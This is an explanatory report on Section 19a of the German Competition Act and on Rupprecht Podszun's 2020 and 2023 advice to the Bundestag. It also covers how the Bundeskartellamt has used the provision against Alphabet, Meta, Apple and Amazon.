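# Rupprecht Podszun on Section 19a of the German Competition Act and the Bundeskartellamt's digital powers

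## What is Section 19a, and who is Rupprecht Podszun?

Section 19a is a provision of the German Competition Act (Gesetz gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen, or GWB) on the conduct of very large digital companies. It allows the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, to declare that a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets" and then forbid it particular practices, such as favouring its own products over those of rivals that depend on its platform. The authority need not prove that the company dominates the market concerned. The Bundestag's *GWB-Digitalisierungsgesetz* (2021), the tenth amendment to the GWB, introduced the provision, which took effect on 19 January 2021. The Bundeskartellamt has since given five companies this status: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

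Rupprecht Podszun, a professor of competition law in Düsseldorf, appeared as an expert before the Bundestag, the German parliament, while it was working on the amendment in 2020, and he has analysed Section 19a since then. His arguments are hard to follow without knowing the older law that Section 19a supplements, so this section explains that law first.

### Ordinary abuse control and its pace

German law allows a company to be dominant but forbids it to use that position to discriminate against, impede or exploit others, as the Bundeskartellamt's *Control of abusive practices* explains. The legal scholar Wurmnest (2012), in *Abuse of a Dominant Position*, writes that dominant companies are treated differently because competition no longer restrains them, so a business practice that is welcome from a small firm can do harm when a dominant one adopts it.

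The authority therefore has to define a market before it can object to a company's conduct, by working out which products customers treat as substitutes. Under Section 19 of the GWB and its EU counterpart, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it then has to prove that the company dominates that market and that the conduct is an abuse. Proving abuse usually involves weighing the harm to competition against any gains in efficiency. The company can dispute each of these findings, first before the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court and then before the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court.

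Lawmakers thought this too slow for digital platforms. Many platforms become more useful as more people use them (economists call this a network effect), and a company that already holds a lot of data can improve its service faster than a newcomer. Both effects push a market towards a single provider, and once one provider dominates, a prohibition may come too late to bring rivals back.

The standard example is the Bundeskartellamt's case against Facebook over how it processed user data. The German federal government's report to parliament on its experience with Section 19a, *Bericht gemäß § 19a Absatz 4 des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), gives the timeline. The authority opened the case in March 2016 and reached a decision in February 2019, after two years and eleven months. Review by the German courts and the European Court of Justice took another four years and five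 months. The case closed in October 2024, eight years and seven months after it opened, when Meta had withdrawn its appeal and the Düsseldorf court had not ruled on the substance.

The Facebook case is extreme because the referral to the European court lengthened it, and nobody knew how long it would take when the Bundestag voted. Lawmakers were using a lower estimate of at least three years of litigation before a final ruling. Still, the courts took longer than the authority did, so giving the Bundeskartellamt easier things to prove would have dealt with only part of the delay.

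Lawmakers also considered the old rules too narrow. A company with a strong position in one market can use it to expand into another where it is still small, but it doesn't meet the dominance test in the second market until it has already won that market. The legislature wanted to protect competition in markets that nobody yet dominates, and speeding up the old procedure would not have achieved that.

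### The first step: designation

Section 19a(1) covers only companies that are active "to a significant extent" on the markets described in Section 18(3a) of the GWB, which are multi-sided markets and networks. The quotation is from the English text, *Abusive Conduct of Undertakings of Paramount Significance for Competition Across Markets*, on deceptive.design, a website about manipulative design.

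The Mannheim-based lawyer Franck and economist Peitz (2021) explain the two terms in *Digital Platforms and the New 19a Tool in the German Competition Act*. A multi-sided platform brings together groups of users who need each other, as an app store does with developers and phone owners. In a network, such as a messaging app, users benefit directly from one another's presence. Taken literally, the terms cover a great deal, including shopping centres, credit cards and newspapers funded by advertising. The word "significant" narrows the scope. Franck and Peitz give the example of Klöckner, a steel distributor whose online trading platform made 0.0024 per cent of the group's sales in 2020. Klöckner would not meet this first requirement. Carmakers arguably would not have met it in 2021 either, though Franck and Peitz thought that could change as cars become platforms for apps and payments.

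A company that clears the hurdle must also have paramount significance for competition across markets. The Bundeskartellamt has to consider five factors in particular:

- a dominant position on one or more markets;
- financial strength or access to other resources;
- vertical integration (activity at several stages of the same supply chain) and activity on markets that are related in other ways;
- access to data that matter for competition;
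- importance for other companies' access to customers and suppliers, and the influence over their business that comes with it.

The list is open-ended and contains no thresholds for turnover or user numbers. Dominance is one of several factors, so the authority can rely on it in the markets where it finds it, without having to establish dominance in every market where the company does business.

The resulting decision, called the designation, lasts five years from the day it becomes final, so an unsuccessful appeal postpones the start of the term. Designation alone forbids nothing, and a company found to have paramount significance can carry on as before, subject to the ordinary rules in Sections 19 and 20 of the GWB.

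### The second step: the conduct proceeding

Only after designation, or together with it in a single decision, can the Bundeskartellamt prohibit a practice. Subsection (2) contains seven groups of them. In plain words, they are:

1. Self-preferencing: favouring its own offers over those of competitors when it controls access to customers or suppliers, for instance by displaying them more prominently or pre-installing only its own.
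2. Obstructing other companies where their route to market runs through it, for instance by making it harder for them to advertise or reach buyers through other channels.
3. Impeding competitors on a market where it could expand quickly, even without being dominant there, for instance by tying one product to another.
4. Using the data it has collected to raise barriers to entry, or demanding terms that allow this, for instance by giving users no real choice about combining data from different services.
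5. Refusing or hampering interoperability (the ability of different products to work together) or data portability (the ability to take one's data elsewhere), and so impeding competition.
6. Giving business customers too little information to judge the scope, quality or success of a service.
7. Demanding disproportionate benefits for handling another company's offers, such as data or rights it does not need in order to display them.

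Franck and Peitz describe the seven groups as exhaustive. But the examples within them are only illustrations, and several groups are worded broadly, so the authority can apply them to practices nobody had thought of in 2021.

The company can defend itself by showing an objective justification, meaning good reasons for what it does, but it bears the burden of proof. In an ordinary case, the Bundeskartellamt itself has to investigate and balance the good and bad effects of a practice. Under Section 19a, the company has to put forward its reasons and prove them, and if the evidence is inconclusive, it loses the point. This reversal applies only to the justification, so the authority must still establish that the conduct falls within one of the seven groups. The Bundeskartellamt's *Rules for the digital economy* says the reversal "does not exist in this form" in traditional abuse control. The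 words "in this form" are needed because, as Franck and Peitz point out, a similar rule already applied to some discriminatory practices.

Instead of prohibiting conduct, the authority can accept commitments, which are changes that the company offers and the authority makes binding, or decide not to open a case at all. Under ordinary competition law, which binds companies directly, a rival can go to court over a breach without waiting for the authority. The seven groups in Section 19a bind nobody until the Bundeskartellamt issues an order. Franck and Peitz think this discretion brings the authority's role closer to that of a regulator. Once the authority has issued a prohibition, it can fine a company that violates it, and other market participants can sue for an injunction or damages.

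Under Section 73(5) of the GWB, a company that wants to challenge a decision under Section 19a goes straight to the BGH, which hears the case as first and last instance. The BGH therefore has to assess the facts as well as the law, which is unusual for it. Skipping a lower court shortens the process, but as a court of last instance the BGH may still have to refer questions of EU law to the European Court of Justice. Such a referral lengthened the Facebook case.

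The mechanism looks likely to stay as it is for now. The government's August 2026 bill for the next amendment, *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would delete only subsection (4) of Section 19a, which contains a duty to report to parliament that the government had met in April. The bill was still under debate in October, and Jeglinski (2026) reported for the Bundestag in *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* that experts disagreed about the reform as a whole.

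### An invented case: the phone and the running app

Suppose a company called Kestrel makes the operating system on 45 per cent of the phones in Germany and runs the only app store for it. Kestrel also has a running app, which perhaps one runner in twenty uses. Kestrel now pre-installs the app on all of these phones, bars phone makers from pre-installing any other running app, and puts its own at the top of the store's search results.

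Under ordinary abuse control, the Bundeskartellamt would have trouble with the running app, because Kestrel is nowhere near dominant in that market. It would have to base its case on Kestrel's phone operating system instead. It would then need to show that phone operating systems are a separate market, that a 45 per cent share amounts to dominance, and how Kestrel's power over the operating system leads to an abuse against makers of running apps. The authority might win on all three points, but the case could stall on any of them.

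Under Section 19a, the Bundeskartellamt begins with Kestrel as a whole. The app store connects phone owners with developers, which makes it a multi-sided market, and Kestrel is active on it to a significant extent. The authority looks at Kestrel's share of operating systems, its cash, the data it collects from phones and developers' dependence on it to reach its users. The running app hardly matters at this stage. If the Bundeskartellamt designates Kestrel, the app will still be on every phone and at the top of the search results the next day, and a rival developer who goes to court cannot rely on Section 19a.

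The authority then opens a conduct proceeding. Exclusive pre-installation and more favourable presentation are the two examples in the first group of practices, so the authority can fit the conduct to the text fairly easily, and nobody has to calculate shares of a market for running apps. Kestrel answers that outside apps drain the battery and leak health data. It may be right, but it has to prove this and show why the danger justifies its conduct. Its tests might convince the authority that a pre-installed app needs access to sensors that outsiders should not have, but that would not justify the search ranking. Since the exception applies only "to the extent" that conduct is justified, the authority could prohibit the ranking without prohibiting the pre-installation.

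Kestrel might end the case by offering a neutral ranking as a commitment. Otherwise it can challenge the prohibition at the BGH. If the prohibition stands and Kestrel ignores it, the Bundeskartellamt may fine the company, and the rival developer then has grounds to sue.

Justification is the hard part of this example. Pre-installing an app is convenient for many users but bad for rival developers, and Section 19a does not specify how much convenience is needed to outweigh a given degree of exclusion. Franck and Peitz called weighing pro- and anticompetitive effects the key challenge of the new tool. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is thin, but not which effects the authority should count.

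### Rupprecht Podszun

Podszun's work also covers the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU regulation that imposes duties on large platform companies, called gatekeepers. The European Commission enforces the DMA. The duties apply directly to the services that the Commission names when it designates a gatekeeper, so it does not need to issue a separate order for each practice.

According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Prof. Dr. Rupprecht Podszun*, Podszun took his doctorate in Munich in 2003 with a thesis on international antitrust procedure and worked at the Bundeskartellamt from 2005 to 2007. He was a case handler there, according to a short biography from the European University Institute, *Rupprecht Podszun*. He left more than thirteen years before Section 19a took effect, so he did not work on any case under it as an official. His time there gave him a practical sense of how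 an authority builds a case, and perhaps some sympathy for its difficulties.

Podszun worked at the Max Planck Institute in Munich and held a chair in Bayreuth before taking up his present chair in Düsseldorf in October 2016. He became dean of the law faculty there in April 2026. He has edited a commentary on the DMA and advised lawmakers. The Bundestag's economic committee heard him on amendments to the GWB in 2017 and 2020, and the European Parliament heard him on the DMA in 2021. He is therefore well informed about what lawmakers intended, but when he later judges how Section 19a has worked, he is partly judging a debate in which he took a side.

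The federal government appointed Podszun to the Monopolies Commission, an independent body with five members, on 1 July 2024. The commission advises the government and legislature on competition policy, and the BGH on request, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Rupprecht Podszun appointed to the German Monopolies Commission* (2024). Its advice to the BGH is relevant here because the BGH is the only court that hears appeals under Section 19a. Podszun wrote his pre-July 2024 publications without holding any such office. The commission's reports are joint work and should not be read as his personal opinion.

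When he was appointed to the Monopolkommission, Podszun said competition was under pressure both from the growing power of individual corporations and from louder calls for state intervention (Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, *Rupprecht Podszun in die Monopolkommission berufen*). "Competition is not a panacea", he added. His remarks suggest that he wants the state to keep markets open and is wary of it doing much more, which is a fairly traditional position in German competition law.

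Most recently, in 2025/26, Podszun co-chaired a commission on competition and artificial intelligence at the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy, alongside Rolf Schumann of the technology company Schwarz Digits and the AI entrepreneur Sebastian Thrun. Its members included executives from Deutsche Telekom, SAP and Siemens, companies with commercial interests in the subject. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Final meeting of the expert commission on AI and competition* (2026) reports that the commission presented seven principles and 20 recommendations to the government on 28 April 2026.

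The final report of the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026), recommends that the government consistently support the enforcement of both the DMA and Section 19a. The commission adopted its recommendations as a body and expressly warned that they do not necessarily reflect the opinion of any individual member, so this one can't simply be quoted as Podszun's view. Podszun did write the scientific commentary printed with the recommendations, together with three Düsseldorf researchers, and he is the only commission member who signed it as an author.

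## What did Podszun advise parliament about the new powers?

Podszun gave his most detailed advice on Section 19a before it became law, in a written opinion of 19 November 2020 for the Bundestag's economic committee, which held its hearing six days later. The opinion covered the government's bill for the tenth amendment and four opposition motions. He supported Section 19a but doubted that the Bundeskartellamt could apply it quickly, and most of his proposals follow from that doubt.

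### Too little, too late

Podszun (2020), in *Die 10. Novelle des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen (GWB)*, argued in deliberately provocative terms that competition law was achieving too little, too late. The European Commission's cases against Google and the Bundeskartellamt's against Facebook still had no final ruling, and little had changed in practice. Meanwhile, the technology companies had become so large that Apple alone was worth more than the thirty companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, combined.

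Podszun put part of the blame on competition lawyers. Since about 2000 they had relied more and more on economic analysis of how a practice affects welfare. He thought this approach was sensible in itself but had become one-sided in recent years. In his view, the GWB reflects an idea of what an economy is for as well as an economic model, and he wanted it to protect the freedom of companies and consumers to make their own decisions. He had developed that idea earlier in 2020, in an expert report on platform regulation for the Deutscher Juristentag, the German lawyers' congress. He also insisted that elected institutions, not platforms, should set the rules of the economy.

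This could easily lead to a list of forbidden practices, which might also include some that do more good than harm.

### What he welcomed in the draft

Podszun credited the draft with three achievements. One was creating a new kind of addressee, the company with paramount significance across markets. He argued that some companies now provide the infrastructure on which others compete, and that their position no longer seems open to challenge. He described such a company as having spun a web in which it can pull several threads, typically because it controls an operating system.

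The draft's rules of conduct were also more concrete than those in Sections 19 and 20. Podszun compared the new rules to the blacklists in German law on unfair commercial practices and on standard contract terms. He conceded that they brought competition law closer to regulation in advance, but this did not alarm him, since business law has many rules on conduct.

The third achievement was a move away from narrowly defined markets, so that the authority could consider the links between them. Podszun left open whether these changes amounted to a revolution, but called them an appropriate development of the law.

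### Exact wording or automatic bans

Podszun mainly criticised the draft's five groups of prohibitions. They were worded so broadly that the Bundeskartellamt would have to spell out in an order what a company must stop doing. He called this an invitation to complicated and lengthy proceedings.

The draft allowed the authority to forbid self-preferencing, where a company favours its own offers when it provides access to markets, but gave no examples. In a 2015 case about Porsche tuning, the BGH had held that in principle nobody has to promote a competitor to their own detriment, unless competitors cannot otherwise present their own work properly to the market. A company could argue at length about whether that exception applied to it. Podszun therefore suggested putting examples into the statute, such as ranking one's own offers higher in search results, pre-installing one's own services,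 or raising rivals' costs through fees and restricted interfaces. On data, he objected to platforms studying their merchants' transactions and then entering the market to compete with them, which he considered free-riding.

He also wanted a single defence of objective justification for every group, with the burden of proof on the company. The draft allowed that defence for four of the five groups. The remaining group, on impeding competitors in markets where a company could expand quickly, covered only "unfair" conduct, and Podszun wanted that word deleted. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 95. Sitzung* (2020), Daniela Seeliger, a lawyer at the firm Linklaters, told the committee that the Bundeskartellamt would have to show that the conduct is unfair if the word stayed, but the company would have to show that its conduct is justified if it were deleted. She thought the reversed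 burden very strict for a new provision.

The Greens and the Left Party wanted to go further and have the prohibitions apply automatically to every designated company. Podszun agreed that this would make the law more powerful, since the authority would no longer need a separate order for each practice. But he thought this would work only if the rules were much more precise. Under the draft, a company would learn from the order what it had to change. If the prohibitions applied automatically, it would have to work this out from the statute, and the wording was too loose for that. As a compromise, he proposed making the prohibitions far more precise but keeping both the order and the defence.

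However, Podszun also warned that precise, fixed lists can "fossilise", because a rule that makes sense today may look quite different in a few years, and the serious practices may turn out to be ones that nobody can yet foresee. At the hearing he described how, after the authority forbids something, the company comes up with its next programming interface and its ecosystem (its set of connected products and services) expands by another route. A general clause handles such moves better but tends to lead to long proceedings. Podszun had no complete answer and advised parliament to watch how the list worked and adjust it if necessary.

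Podszun wanted exact wording so that the rules could be applied quickly and open wording so that they would last, but no draft can fully provide both. Broad groups of conduct with examples are a reasonable compromise, although they speed up enforcement most when the conduct resembles an example.

Podszun also recommended that designated companies report their mergers to the authority, provided there is a sufficient link to Germany. His concern was "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a possible rival early and so removes it from the market. He cited Facebook's purchases of WhatsApp and Instagram as examples of how buying potential rivals had strengthened the big platforms. He acknowledged that the hope of being bought can spur start-ups to innovate, and that customers may benefit when a large company integrates a start-up's product. He therefore proposed a mild measure that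 would at least let the authority know what these companies are buying.

### Data access on paper

The bill also contained new rights to other companies' data. Because these were in Sections 19 and 20, they applied to far more companies than the few Section 19a was meant for. Podszun considered the rights far-reaching as written but expected them to remain ineffective in practice.

If a repair firm convinces a court that it needs data from the machines it services, the court still has to decide which data the manufacturer must hand over, in what format, how often and at what price. The manufacturer can invoke trade secrets or the protection of personal data on each point. If the judge tells the two sides to negotiate, the stronger one can delay until the right to the data is useless. Podszun pointed to patent law, where experience with similar claims to access "teaches humility".

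Podszun proposed that courts rule only on whether a right to access data exists, and that an ombudsperson for the industry then quickly settle the details with binding effect. Data trustees, independent bodies that manage access to data, could ease some of the conflicts over confidentiality.

The car industry feared the opposite problem. Ralf Scheibach of the industry association VDA told the Bundestag committee that such open-ended rights could expose German manufacturers, large and small, to a wave of lawsuits over data in which they had invested billions. Both men may have been right, since a vaguely worded right can lead to many lawsuits while giving claimants little access to data.

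### Should Germany have waited for Europe?

Critics of the bill argued that companies operating worldwide need European rules. Podszun agreed that a European solution would "undoubtedly" be better, but said there was none. The Commission was expected to present its proposals on 9 December 2020, but turning them into law could take many months, and the outcome was uncertain. He added that the EU depends on member states going first, and that without the German bill and the Bundeskartellamt's cases against Facebook and Amazon, the Commission might never have started its own initiative.

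That is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't resolve what happens once both sets of rules exist. Podszun thought this did not need settling yet. The economist Achim Wambach was more worried and told the committee that Germany should avoid creating a parallel set of rules. He wanted a review after two or three years to check whether the German provision still fitted with European law and whether it had held back innovation.

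Podszun supported Section 19a but expected it to have a limited effect. He cited the government's forecast that only two proceedings under it would end in an order within five years. He expected the revised Section 20 to matter more in practice. Section 20 protects companies that depend on a more powerful one, but before the amendment, only small and medium-sized firms could invoke its rules on dependence. They often lacked the money or courage to sue a business partner they could not do without. The amendment opened this protection to large companies, which can better afford a lawsuit, so Podszun expected more cases.

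### From five groups to seven

The committee changed Section 19a considerably. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2021), its report of 13 January 2021, prints the government's draft next to the revised text. These are the main differences:

| Subject | Government draft, 2020 | Enacted text, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preferencing | General wording only | Examples: more favourable display, exclusive pre-installation |
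| Obstructing other companies' route to market | No such group | New group, with examples |
| Impeding rivals where the company can expand quickly | Only if unfair and likely to impair competition considerably | Both conditions deleted; examples on tying and bundling |
| Use of data | Data from a market that the company dominates | Any competitively relevant data it has collected; two examples |
| Interoperability and data portability | Hampering | Refusing or hampering |
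| Information for business customers | Included | Unchanged |
| Disproportionate benefits | No such group | New group, with examples |
| Objective justification | Four of five groups | All seven groups |

Several of these changes match Podszun's recommendations: the examples, the deletion of "unfair", the uniform defence and the wider range of practices. As he had advised, the prohibitions still applied only after the Bundeskartellamt issued an order. The Greens had wanted automatic prohibitions but voted for the bill in committee.

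Parliament may not have taken these ideas from Podszun. At the hearing, Bundeskartellamt president Andreas Mundt and Seeliger both asked for examples before he spoke. The clearest trace of his opinion is a question from Falko Mohrs, a Social Democrat member of the governing coalition, who thanked him for it and raised two of its proposals, adding examples and deleting "unfair". At least one member of the majority therefore knew what Podszun had suggested, which is some evidence that parliament considered his advice, but not that the text would have been different without him.

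The committee's reasons for the examples resemble his. It expected them to make the law clearer and proceedings faster, because conduct that matches an example indicates a breach of that example's group. Conduct that matches no example is not presumed lawful. But the committee also broadened some of the groups. The group on data, for instance, no longer requires dominance in the market where the company collected the data. The committee's version is therefore clearer than the draft about typical cases but less clear about its outer limits.

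The Bundestag deliberately left the wording on data access open so that it could cover future technology. It recommended that the authority and the courts entrust the choice of data to an ombudsman or trustee, preferably with arrangements for each industry. This is close to Podszun's idea, but a recommendation does not give an ombudsman binding powers. His proposal on mergers had less success. The Bundestag asked the government to press for powers against killer acquisitions at European level, and Section 19a contains no duty to report them.

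### The weighing that remains

Franck and Peitz considered weighing good and bad effects the hardest part of Section 19a. It is also awkward for Podszun, who considered the analysis of effects overdone, because that analysis can return when a company argues that its conduct is objectively justified. The committee's explanation calls for weighing interests, including the freedom of competition, the company's legitimate room for manoeuvre and any benefits of its conduct for competition. Data protection and IT security may also count. The authority also remains responsible for establishing facts that the company cannot prove but official investigators can. More precise prohibitions make it quicker to establish that conduct is covered, but they do much less to shorten the assessment of whether it is justified.

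Podszun's comparison with blacklists in other fields is only a partial answer to Franck and Peitz's other point, that the Bundeskartellamt comes to resemble a regulator. The law on unfair commercial practices applies to businesses generally, and competitors can enforce it in court, but under Section 19a the authority chooses which companies and practices to pursue.

Torsten Körber, a competition law professor in Cologne, opposed the provision more firmly, and Podszun cited him in 2020 as a clear critic of the draft. They disagreed again in 2023, when the government proposed a power that did not require any prohibited conduct.

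### Section 32f: intervening without an infringement

The eleventh amendment to the GWB introduced Section 32f in 2023. It lets the Bundeskartellamt order remedies, even if no company has broken the law, when it finds a significant and continuing disturbance of competition after a sector inquiry, which examines a whole industry. In extreme cases the Bundeskartellamt can make a company sell parts of its business. The government's draft reserved such forced sales for dominant companies and those designated under Section 19a.

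Podszun and Tristan Rohner, then a postdoctoral researcher at his chair, supported the power in *Neue Befugnisse für das Bundeskartellamt* (2023), an opinion for the same committee. They saw two gaps in the existing law. First, a company may become dominant by growing or because its rivals give up, and then neither merger control nor abuse control can undo its position. Second, a few suppliers may watch each other's prices and adjust their own in parallel without making an agreement.

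Körber and others objected that intervention without an infringement broke with the system of competition law. Körber and the industry federation BDI also warned that the authority could start designing markets. Podszun and Rohner replied that economists since Adam Smith have regarded market power itself, and not just its abuse, as a market failure. They also expected the power to be used rarely, since the Bundeskartellamt had completed only 16 sector inquiries since 2005. That number supports their point about frequency but is little guide to how far-reaching a single intervention might be.

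However, Podszun and Rohner took the danger of overreach seriously. Three officials normally decide a case at the Bundeskartellamt, and one of them does most of the work. After a long inquiry, that person may be tempted to produce results that justify the effort. They therefore wanted a second decision division, another of the authority's independent decision-making units, to approve each finding and each remedy. They also proposed a round table with everyone affected to seek solutions by agreement. But they wanted to delete a clause that allowed the new power only where the ordinary ones would probably not suffice. They feared that a court might strike down a finding merely because it thought an ordinary cartel case would have worked, forcing the authority to start again.

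Podszun became more favourable to break-ups between 2020 and 2023. In 2020 he advised against allowing them without an abuse, because he expected years of litigation, and he saw no need for such a rule in the GWB at that time. In 2023 he and Rohner welcomed forced sales as a last resort and considered the rule well drafted, but predicted that the authority would hardly ever use it.

The 2023 opinion is also slightly at odds with his earlier wish for more precise prohibitions. Podszun and Rohner wrote that defining ever more forbidden practices had in some ways reached its limits. They argued that picking out individual acts may miss the real problem and ends in micromanagement, while selling part of a business can be a clean cut that leaves the company free afterwards. They were writing about entrenched markets in general, so Podszun was not withdrawing his support for Section 19a. But the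 same objection applies to an authority that forbids one practice by a platform and then has to deal with the next.

The Bundeskartellamt did not use the new power right away. Its first proceeding aimed at remedies under Section 32f opened in March 2025 and concerned price quotations in the wholesale fuel trade.

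## How has the Bundeskartellamt used Section 19a against the five companies?

The Bundeskartellamt has designated five companies under Section 19a and pursued four of them over particular practices. By early December 2026 it had issued one prohibition, against Amazon, which has appealed. In the other cases that have ended, the company changed its practice or promised to.

### The five designations

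On 28 January 2021, nine days after Section 19a took effect, the Bundeskartellamt announced that it was applying the provision to Facebook, and it did the same for Amazon in May. A week later it opened two proceedings against Google, one on its significance across markets and one on its data processing terms, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Proceeding against Google based on new rules for large digital players* (2021).

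| Company | Designation announced | Appeal | Five years end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | January 2022 | No | Early 2027 |
| Meta | May 2022 | No | Mid-2027 |
| Amazon | July 2022 | Yes, BGH rejected it in April 2024 | April 2029 |
| Apple | April 2023 | Yes, BGH rejected it in March 2025 | March 2030 |
| Microsoft | September 2024 | No | Autumn 2029 |

Only Amazon and Apple appealed their designations, according to the International Bar Association's *Digital platform regulation*. Because the five years start only when a decision becomes final, Amazon will keep its status until 2029 and Apple until 2030, while Alphabet's and Meta's will end in 2027. In November 2022, while Amazon's appeal was pending, the Bundeskartellamt extended two ongoing cases against the company to Section 19a, according to the authority's *Proceedings against Amazon*.

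Alphabet's designation, which the Bundeskartellamt (2022) announced on 5 January 2022, is the first to expire. The authority had apparently not announced a renewal by early December 2026, and the law firm SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026) mentions none. If the designation lapses, the authority must make a new one before it can prohibit any other conduct by Google under Section 19a.

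### Google's data, news and maps

Google can combine what a person searches for, watches and writes across its services, and a rival with a single service cannot build a comparable profile. The Bundeskartellamt wanted users to have a real choice about this. Google offered commitments, which the authority made binding. According to the German federal government's April 2026 report, they essentially extend Article 5(2) of the DMA to further Google services. That article requires a gatekeeper to obtain consent before combining personal data from different services, but it covers only the services the European Commission has named. The authority worked closely with the Commission so that Google could implement both sets of duties together. The report contains no figures on how many users have since refused consent, so it is hard to tell whether rivals have gained anything.

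A smaller case concerned Google News Showcase, a service in which publishers present their articles in a format that Google sets. The Bundeskartellamt worried that News Showcase could displace similar services and unfairly disadvantage participating publishers. It obtained improvements for publishers in December 2023, according to its *Proceedings against Alphabet/Google*.

The Google Automotive Services case concerned bundling, a more familiar problem. Google offered carmakers its maps, app store and voice assistant for in-car screens only as a package, so a manufacturer that wanted Google Maps, the market leader, had to take the other two as well. This made it hard for other companies to sell competing assistants. The Bundeskartellamt (2023) objected in June 2023, and in April 2025 Google committed to licensing each service separately, so carmakers can now combine Google's maps with another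 company's assistant.

Google made commitments on its Maps Platform at the same time. Delivery firms, retailers and route-planning apps license maps, traffic data and information about places from this platform. In some situations, Google barred them from using these with another supplier's maps. The restriction mattered most for data on shops and sights, where no other supplier matches Google, because businesses that needed those data could not freely show them on a rival's map. Google lifted these restrictions in April 2025.

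The Bundesregierung argues that the Bundeskartellamt acted on the car bundle just before the market tipped, meaning before one supplier was so far ahead that the others could no longer catch up. This is difficult to check because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. At the time, Bundeskartellamt president Mundt spoke more cautiously of the commitments' "potential to effect far-reaching changes in the market" (Bundeskartellamt, 2025).

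The commitments have not ended the authority's concerns about maps in cars. Google recently introduced the Google Automotive SDK, a software kit that manufacturers can use to build map and navigation functions into their vehicles, and has announced that it will reorganise what it offers them. In *Bundeskartellamt prüft Googles Kartendienste für Autos*, Hesse (2026) reported in November that the authority was asking carmakers and rival map providers whether the planned changes were enough.

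### Meta's headsets

Meta planned to require every German user of its Quest 2 virtual reality headset to have a Facebook account. The Bundeskartellamt feared that this would tie users more closely to Meta's services and make it harder for competitors to enter the market. Lawmakers had intended Section 19a to address this sort of move into a young market.

Meta gave way and now lets people use the headset with a separate Meta account, in Germany and elsewhere. The authority then raised no objection to the start of German sales, but reserved the right to keep watching how Meta presents the choice. The Bundesregierung considers the case essentially closed and presents it as an example of early intervention. That seems fair, since the authority dealt with the tie before the headset went on sale in Germany. The remedy is modest, however, because users who avoid Facebook still need a Meta account.

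### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency system has required third-party apps to ask iPhone and iPad users for permission before tracking them across different companies' services. Publishers and advertisers use such tracking to show personalised advertising, and six German media and advertising associations complained to the Bundeskartellamt in 2021.

The Bundeskartellamt opened a proceeding against Apple in June 2022. It objected that Apple's own apps had more favourable consent prompts than those of other developers (Reuters, *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*). In February 2025, it took the preliminary view that this could amount to unequal treatment and self-preferencing. Apple proposed changes, which the authority began testing in December with app publishers, industry associations and data protection authorities (SZA,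 *Wichtige Entwicklungen im deutschen Kartellrecht im 2. Halbjahr 2025*, 2026).

The case ended with commitments in a decision dated 13 August 2026, which the authority announced four days later. Apple will remove the warning hand and the word "tracking" from the prompt. App publishers get up to 4,000 characters to explain why advertising pays for their apps, and three ways to avoid asking the same user for consent twice, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). Apple must make the changes within four months of receiving the decision, which means by mid-December 2026 if the decision reached it promptly. The commitments last seven years, and an independent trustee monitors them.

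News outlets disagree about where the changes apply. The Next Web's *Apple bows to Germany and rewrites its tracking-consent rules* reports that they apply across almost all of the EU. iClarified (2026) reports that they apply only to users whose device and App Store billing address are in Germany, though the authority thinks they may influence the design elsewhere in the EU. iClarified's account is probably right, because it is more specific and fits PPC Land's.

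The complainants are only partly satisfied. ZAW's *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach of antitrust* (2026), a statement by the German advertising federation, calls the outcome a major success but says the commitments are too weak given what it describes as a clear finding that Apple broke the law. Reuters wrote only of a potential breach, which is safer because the case ended without a prohibition. ZAW has a commercial interest, since its industry earns more when more people agree to personalised advertising. Mundt's standard was that people who refuse must be able to decide as freely and with as much information as people who consent. More users may well agree to a prompt without a warning hand, which would be a gain if the old prompt frightened them but not if it informed them.

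### Amazon's price caps

Amazon sells goods on its own marketplace alongside independent sellers, and it uses automated systems to check those sellers' prices. When a price exceeds a limit that Amazon has calculated for the product, Amazon may remove the offer or keep it out of the "Buy Box", the prominent position through which customers make a large share of their purchases. Sellers generally cannot work out how Amazon calculates the limit.

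The Bundeskartellamt (2025) sent Amazon its preliminary objections on 2 June 2025 and announced a prohibition on 5 February 2026. It considered the price caps a way for Amazon to control the prices of sellers it competes with. A seller that has to stay below the cap may be unable to cover its costs and may eventually leave the marketplace. SZA also describes a wider concern that Amazon could steer the general price level on its marketplace and use it against online shops elsewhere. PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third party seller prices on marketplace* points out that if Amazon's marketplace immediately matches every price cut by an outside shop, that shop wins few customers by cutting its prices and has less reason to try.

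Competition authorities rarely forbid price caps, because shoppers benefit from low prices. Amazon argues that without its controls it would promote uncompetitive or even abusive prices. The authority partly accepts this, and Mundt said Amazon may intervene in absolutely exceptional cases such as price gouging. The two sides still disagree about how far Amazon may go in controlling less extreme prices. Lower prices today have to be weighed against weaker competition later, and Section 19a does not specify how to do this.

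The authority also based its prohibition on Section 19 of the GWB and Article 102, the ordinary rules against abuse, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt’s Bonnet*. If the BGH reads Section 19a narrowly, the authority can still rely on those rules. But using them meant it had to prove dominance, which Section 19a was supposed to make unnecessary, so the case is a poor test of how quickly the authority could act under Section 19a alone.

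Amazon had three months to propose how it would comply and nine months to stop. The nine months, counted from the announcement, ended in November 2026, although a court can suspend such an order during an appeal.

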